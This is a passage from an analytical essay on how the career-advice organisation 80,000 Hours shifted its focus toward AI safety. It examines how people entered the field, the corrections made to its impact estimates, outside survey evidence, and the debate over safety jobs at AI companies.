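Two new services had started shortly before the April 2020 post. One, EASCM, offered mentoring to students and recent graduates, and the other advised people on careers in animal advocacy. The forum's reference entry on *career advising* lists two organisations besides 80,000 Hours: Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which covers a wide range of problems. In October 2021, High Impact Professionals announced itself as a group that helps people already established in their careers.

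These organisations covered several of the gaps, but the readers who needed them would not necessarily find them. One commenter in April 2020 thought the biggest problem was that nobody else was introducing people to effective altruism on a large scale. The 2022 survey suggests that 80,000 Hours was still one of the main introductions. Someone interested in global health could therefore still arrive at a website designed mainly for other people and have to find more suitable advice from there.

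The website did keep some material for them. In April 2020, its job board listed 110 jobs in global health and 50 in work against factory farming. In 2023, 80,000 Hours launched a second edition of the career guide it had dropped in 2019.

### The focus on AI

Some readers came to believe that 80,000 Hours cared only about AI. In a November 2019 post, one forum user described it as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". Another wrote in 2020 that 80,000 Hours had once seemed to want to teach readers how to think about their careers, but by 2018 seemed to want to recruit them into AI and operations jobs.

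Brenton Mayer, a member of staff at 80,000 Hours, ran the early 2020 poll, which compared engaged movement members' guesses about the organisation's views with what his colleagues thought. Those members overestimated the value 80,000 Hours placed on AI careers by a factor of two to five. They also expected it to want about twice as large a share of the movement's workers to go into AI as staff actually wanted.

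The poll was small and informal, but its respondents knew the organisation well, so newer readers may have been at least as confused. The poll covered only the balance between AI and other longtermist work. Critics who thought 80,000 Hours gave too little attention to global poverty had understood its priorities correctly, since it did give poverty a low priority.

One of the anonymous contributors thought this kind of misunderstanding arose because 80,000 Hours wrote as if people would read everything it published, including later corrections, when most would see a headline and remember one simple idea. Staff considered correcting the impression by announcing that most effective altruists should not work on AI, but feared that readers would take this too far. An earlier post about earning money to give away had spread a much stronger message than they intended. They chose gentler measures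 instead, including the podcast interview with Ben Garfinkel and longer lists of promising problems and careers. Wiblin also wrote posts encouraging people to consider a wider range of jobs.

By July 2022, staff thought they had probably overcorrected. They added a note to their mistakes page saying that their recent content seemed more likely to understate than exaggerate how much they prioritised AI. They still thought other problems deserved attention, but considered AI safety "probably the most pressing problem of our time".

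In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) go well. It thought such systems might plausibly exist by 2030. It planned to keep its existing material on other problems online, but people who wanted help with those problems had to rely more on other organisations. The description that staff had rejected as unfair in 2020 was now much closer to the truth, though this time they had stated the priority openly.

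AI's progress since 2019 supports 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI risk. By late 2026, AI had become so capable that it was much harder to object that the technology was too far off to worry about. But this progress does not show that early safety research reduced the danger, or how much more attention AI should have received than engineered pandemics.

It also leaves open whom a careers service should advise. If powerful AI is close, students may not have time to finish long training, which favours 80,000 Hours' 2018 decision to seek people with relevant experience. But safety may also depend on new laws, officials who can enforce them and voters who support them. Advisers who speak to a few hundred people a year cannot reach most of those officials and voters. The right audience depends on whether a shortage of specialists or a lack of political support holds back AI safety more, and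 faster AI progress could make both more urgent.

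## How the change affected the supply of people working on AI safety

### The route into the field

Over half of the people who turned to technical AI safety research in 2017 because of 80,000 Hours had similar stories. They were in their early to mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject and knew of effective altruism without being active in it. According to 80,000 Hours, they found its articles on AI safety more concrete about next steps than anything else they had read, so they applied for an advising call. The adviser helped them judge whether research suited them better than their other options and offered to introduce them to people in the field. Most went on to graduate study in machine learning.

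By December 2017, at least 15 people on this path were at graduate school, some of them at leading research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. One had published a paper on AI safety and three more were working on papers. Wiblin had estimated that fewer than 100 people worked in the whole field, so 15 more would be a large addition. But they were still students, and some might drop out or choose other work.

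The routes into AI policy varied more. Two people already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety. Three others, at top universities, switched to AI policy, and two of them decided to take doctorates in law and political science first.

Because so many people were starting long periods of training, fewer of the rated-10 changes had done any good yet. Staff made these rough estimates for rated-10 changes in all fields:

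| Stage reached | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed plans, but no milestone yet (e.g. still waiting for an offer from a graduate school) | 18% | 30% |
| Reached a milestone, but still building skills | 11% | 30% |
| Already having an impact | 72% | 40% |

80,000 Hours recorded 50 plan changes with a rating of 10 in 2017, but only about 20 of them were already having an impact, and not all of those were in AI.

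Articles seem to have mattered less, and personal contact more, for the more valuable changes. In 2018, 21 of 39 people who had made rated-10 changes told 80,000 Hours that reading its research had mattered most, and 12 chose one-on-one advice. Among 13 people who had made rated-100 changes, only two chose the research, while five chose advice and four chose conversations with people in the community. Staff found that almost all of the most valuable changes had involved some in-person contact.

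### Two published cases

Cullen O'Keefe, a Harvard law student already interested in effective altruism, planned to become a corporate lawyer and donate much of the income, or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 O'Keefe applied to 80,000 Hours for advice, and Peter McIntyre, an adviser, suggested AI policy and introduced O'Keefe to several people in the field. These introductions led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. When Todd published the case in May 2019, O'Keefe worked there part-time and planned to join OpenAI as a research scientist in AI policy after graduating. Both O'Keefe and the staff thought this path would have been quite unlikely without 80,000 Hours.

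Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics in London in 2016 and expected to become an academic. He came across effective altruism in the 80,000 Hours career guide, got involved in the community and decided to switch to AI safety. He then worked as a data scientist at a company where some colleagues shared this interest. An 80,000 Hours adviser put him in touch with several safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning and which jobs to apply for. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, based at the Future of Humanity Institute.

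These cases show that the route could work, since in both an adviser made specific introductions and a research post followed. But staff chose them from their best results, so they are little evidence of how often it worked. It is also unclear what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Kenton had friends and colleagues who could have helped him into the field, and O'Keefe might have heard about AI policy from someone else in effective altruism.

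### A higher bar for technical research

In early 2018, staff spoke to some leading people in AI safety who thought that a technical researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours raised its own bar by less, advising readers in its career review to aim for research only if they could get into a top-ten programme. Staff said that fewer people made large plan changes into technical AI research that year because of the higher bar.

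Some of the people staff had advised in 2017 were still following the old standard after the new one was introduced. Staff were too unsure of the new advice to tell these people to switch, and pointed out that a machine learning degree was also good preparation for AI policy, engineering or well-paid work. 80,000 Hours later wrote that it could have avoided the problem by finding out who was suited to the research before advising people to enter it.

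The fall in numbers was an improvement if the researchers were right, because staff had been encouraging some people to enter a field where they would struggle. But if the researchers were too strict, the new advice turned useful people away. Competition for places has remained fierce. Short research fellowships have since become a common way into technical safety work, and in 2026 many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants.

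### Ajeya Cotra's follow-up

The largest correction to 80,000 Hours' figures came from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of its funders. She contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it a significantly smaller role than staff had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on its tracked plan changes by a factor of two.

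Staff then reviewed their own cases. Of the 21 career changes they had rated 100 or more by the end of 2018, five failed to meet a new, stricter standard. They concluded that they had been too optimistic about how easily they could change the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism, where other people often help with career changes too. Staff called this overoptimism their most important mistake of 2019, though they remained unsure how far to lower their estimates.

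Much of the difference comes from confusing a career that would never have happened with one that would have started later. Suppose a programmer gets advice from 80,000 Hours, moves into AI safety in 2018 and stays until 2038. If she would never have moved otherwise, the advice added 20 years of safety work. If she would have moved in 2020 anyway, it added two. In both cases her career looks the same, and she might sincerely credit 80,000 Hours.

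In practice, an evaluator can only guess how likely she was to move anyway. If there was an 80% chance that she would never have moved and a 20% chance that she would have moved two years later, the expected gain is 16.4 years (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2). If the chances were reversed, it would be 5.6 years. Her answers to a few more questions about her friends and earlier plans could therefore cut the estimate by about two-thirds.

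Even two years may overstate the speed-up. If she had stayed a programmer until 2020, she would have started safety work with more experience. If that experience was worth half a year of safety work, the advice gained only a year and a half. Staff had not properly accounted for this. They also found that they had miscalculated the value of their own time, which probably made 80,000 Hours look more cost-effective than it was.

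In Todd's comparison, each year of work gained took 0.45 years of staff time, a return of about 2.2 to 1. If Cotra's halving of the impact applied to a typical change, the return would be about 1.1 to 1, before counting the money spent. However, Todd's estimate of the work gained was a minimum, and his figures left out any later benefits from work that staff had already done.

After this, staff stopped taking people's word that 80,000 Hours had changed their careers and began asking in more detail about other influences. This still leaves the problem of shared credit, which staff had explained in a footnote to the 2018 review. Suppose one group spends 49 hours helping someone change career and another group spends one hour. Each can claim the whole change if both were necessary, but neither can claim any of it if either would have been enough. If 80,000 Hours, student groups and training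 programmes each count the people they say they brought into AI safety, their counts could therefore add up to more than the number who entered.

### What people in the field say

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people whose careers its staff expected to do a lot of good. Most worked on the long-term future or were interested in doing so. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reported that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The respondents were much like the readers 80,000 Hours wanted to reach.

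Rose asked respondents to name the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, and they could include a parent or a school friend. Answers counted for more if they came from people whose careers Open Philanthropy thought more valuable. On one measure based on these unprompted answers, 80,000 Hours tied for first place with local effective altruism groups. Respondents also rated a list of 34 organisations, writers and discussion groups, and none, including 80,000 Hours, received more than 10% of the total points.

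The survey has weaknesses. Rose noted that it mostly captured success stories and would have missed people whom the movement had put off entirely. The answers also depended on how the questions were asked. Of 50 respondents Rose looked at closely, about a fifth named one influence as among their most important, then preferred a different one when given a list of influences. Open Philanthropy also took advice on the survey's design from leaders of the organisations it was asking about, including 80,000 Hours.

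A second survey, in 2023, had similar results. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that 66 of the 329 respondents (20%) named 80,000 Hours, unprompted, among their top four influences. Only university groups were named more often, by 82. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so not all of them were in AI safety. Bergal was arguing that more people should do this kind of recruitment and training, and works at Coefficient Giving on the team that funds 80,000 Hours. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes Coefficient Giving as 80,000 Hours' primary funder. These are the best outside figures available, but they come from an organisation that was partly judging its own grants.

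Bergal also asked several people how they came to work on AI risk. One of them, Catherine, found 80,000 Hours before university while searching online for career information. Catherine then became interested in AI safety through friends in Oxford's effective altruism group, and did two research fellowships before applying to work at Open Philanthropy. These later steps seem to have mattered at least as much as finding 80,000 Hours.

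In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was the effective altruism resource that had most influenced their careers, but 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their plans. Because the respondents already used 80,000 Hours, the 61% figure is weak evidence of how other people entered the field.

### How people enter the field now

Newcomers have many more places to train than they did in 2017. When 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI how people could best prepare for a job, the leaders most often recommended courses from the training organisation BlueDot, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors (*Survey results*, 2025). Fellowships across the field were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. In 2022, Hilton estimated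 that the whole field had about 300 people. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many fellows will not find or want a permanent job in AI safety, but the number of people trying to enter the field has clearly grown a great deal.

It is hard to say how much these programmes add, for the same reasons it was hard for 80,000 Hours. MATS, which takes about 120 fellows in each round, warned that its survey of former fellows over-represented the most engaged and successful, and that respondents' views of how much the programme had helped them were subjective (MATS 2026).

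The shortage has also shifted towards senior researchers. Many fellows are at the start of their careers and too few senior researchers are available to supervise them, so employers prefer people who can work independently. Experienced people from other fields can find it hard to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, technology and consulting. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. The need for experienced people gives some support to 80,000 Hours' decision in 2018 to look for slightly older readers, though most people aged 25 to 32 are not yet senior enough to run a research team.

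### How much the new strategy added

80,000 Hours clearly brought some people into AI safety, though not necessarily all of them because of the decisions it made between 2017 and 2019. Of the two published cases, O'Keefe's fits the new strategy well. In 2017, after staff had replaced workshops with one-on-one calls, an adviser picked out O'Keefe as a promising applicant and suggested a career that 80,000 Hours had only recently made a priority. Kenton also had a call with an adviser, but he first heard of effective altruism through the 2016 career guide, which was part of the earlier, broader strategy.

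Staff made their own estimate of how much would have happened anyway by predicting what they would record in 2018 if they cut 80,000 Hours back to one person who kept the website running and tracked the results. They expected 25 rated-10 changes and three rated-100 changes across all fields. With the full team, they recorded 38 and 10. The difference of 13 rated-10 changes and seven rated-100 changes overstates the effect of the 2018 work, because staff thought the rated-100 changes came mainly from earlier years.

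Sorting people by when they received advice avoids some of this problem. By the end of 2018, the staff had these figures for rated-100 changes:

| When they received advice | People advised | Rated-100 changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 267 | 4 |
| June–December 2017 | 278 | 4 |
| 2018 | 219 | 1 |

The people advised in late 2017 had made as many such changes as the earlier group, in much less time. Staff would have hoped for this result from more careful selection. But one or two more or fewer cases would change the result, the people advised in 2018 had had little time to act, and all these ratings predate Cotra's correction.

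The later results were less encouraging. In 2020, Todd lowered his estimate of plan changes per staff member in 2018 and 2019 by 20%, and raised his estimate for 2016 and 2017. He was unsure why 2017 had been the best year. He thought the most likely explanation was that the website's audience had grown dramatically between 2015 and 2017, bringing in a new group of people who were ready to change career, and that fewer such people remained once this group had done so.

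If Todd is right, the narrow strategy worked partly because the earlier, broader one had supplied it with readers. Selecting the best people from an existing audience can produce good results for a few years, even if too few new people are arriving to replace those selected. The outside surveys can't be used to test this, since Rose thought most of the influences reported in 2020 dated from 2015 to 2018, which includes the years before 80,000 Hours changed course. Large audiences still matter for recruitment. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that people often first hear about AI safety through podcasts, videos and other public media.

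The decision to put AI first may have affected the supply of AI safety workers more directly than the decision to advise fewer people. Some of the increase in AI safety workers in 2017 was therefore a loss to other fields. That shift benefited the world only if 80,000 Hours was right about which problems mattered most.

### Jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours counted several careers at companies building advanced AI among its successes, including AI strategy research at OpenAI. By the end of 2018, its job board had led to at least one placement at DeepMind. Todd hoped that, if the organisation grew, its headhunters would become a major source of candidates for the safety and policy teams at both companies.

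The objection is that these companies are creating the danger that safety researchers are trying to reduce. A safety team may prevent an accident, but it may also help its employer release powerful systems sooner, or make the company look more responsible than it is. Someone who joins to work on safety can later move to making the systems more capable. The same objection applies to training programmes. One commenter quoted in the discussion of *Survey of AI safety* described most fellowships as "internship programmes for the labs". The commenter thought this was fine, but wanted the field to do more to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations.

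80,000 Hours' main defence of these jobs is that they offer influence. *What should you do next?*, which it wrote for people at leading AI companies, says they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast.

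These examples show that people can use a job at an AI company to improve safety. But two of the three people had their influence after they left, so the examples support gaining experience at a company more than staying there. Like O'Keefe and Kenton, the three were also chosen because they succeeded, which leaves out anyone who joined to work on safety and ended up mainly helping the company compete.

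Opinions about the companies also affect the results of the outside surveys. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy tended to give OpenAI employees a high weight, and those employees tended to say that working at OpenAI had increased the good they could do. As a result, OpenAI ranked much higher in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones. Someone who thought OpenAI was making the world more dangerous would have weighted the same answers very differently.

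A job at an AI company is more clearly a gain for safety if the person does work that the company would otherwise neglect and is willing to object or resign. It is less of a gain if the company would have hired someone just as good, or if the work mostly speeds up its products. A job title alone is not enough to judge this, so a count of people hired by AI companies cannot show how much safer those people made AI.

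80,000 Hours' career advice has gone wrong in another risky field. On a call before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the dangers of some biological research. The person they advised later published work to advance their career, then regretted it because they thought it might help others develop dangerous technologies. By the end of 2018, staff had recorded five plan changes that they believed had made someone's impact worse, and thought there were probably more. They withheld the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the five changes involved going to work for an AI company.
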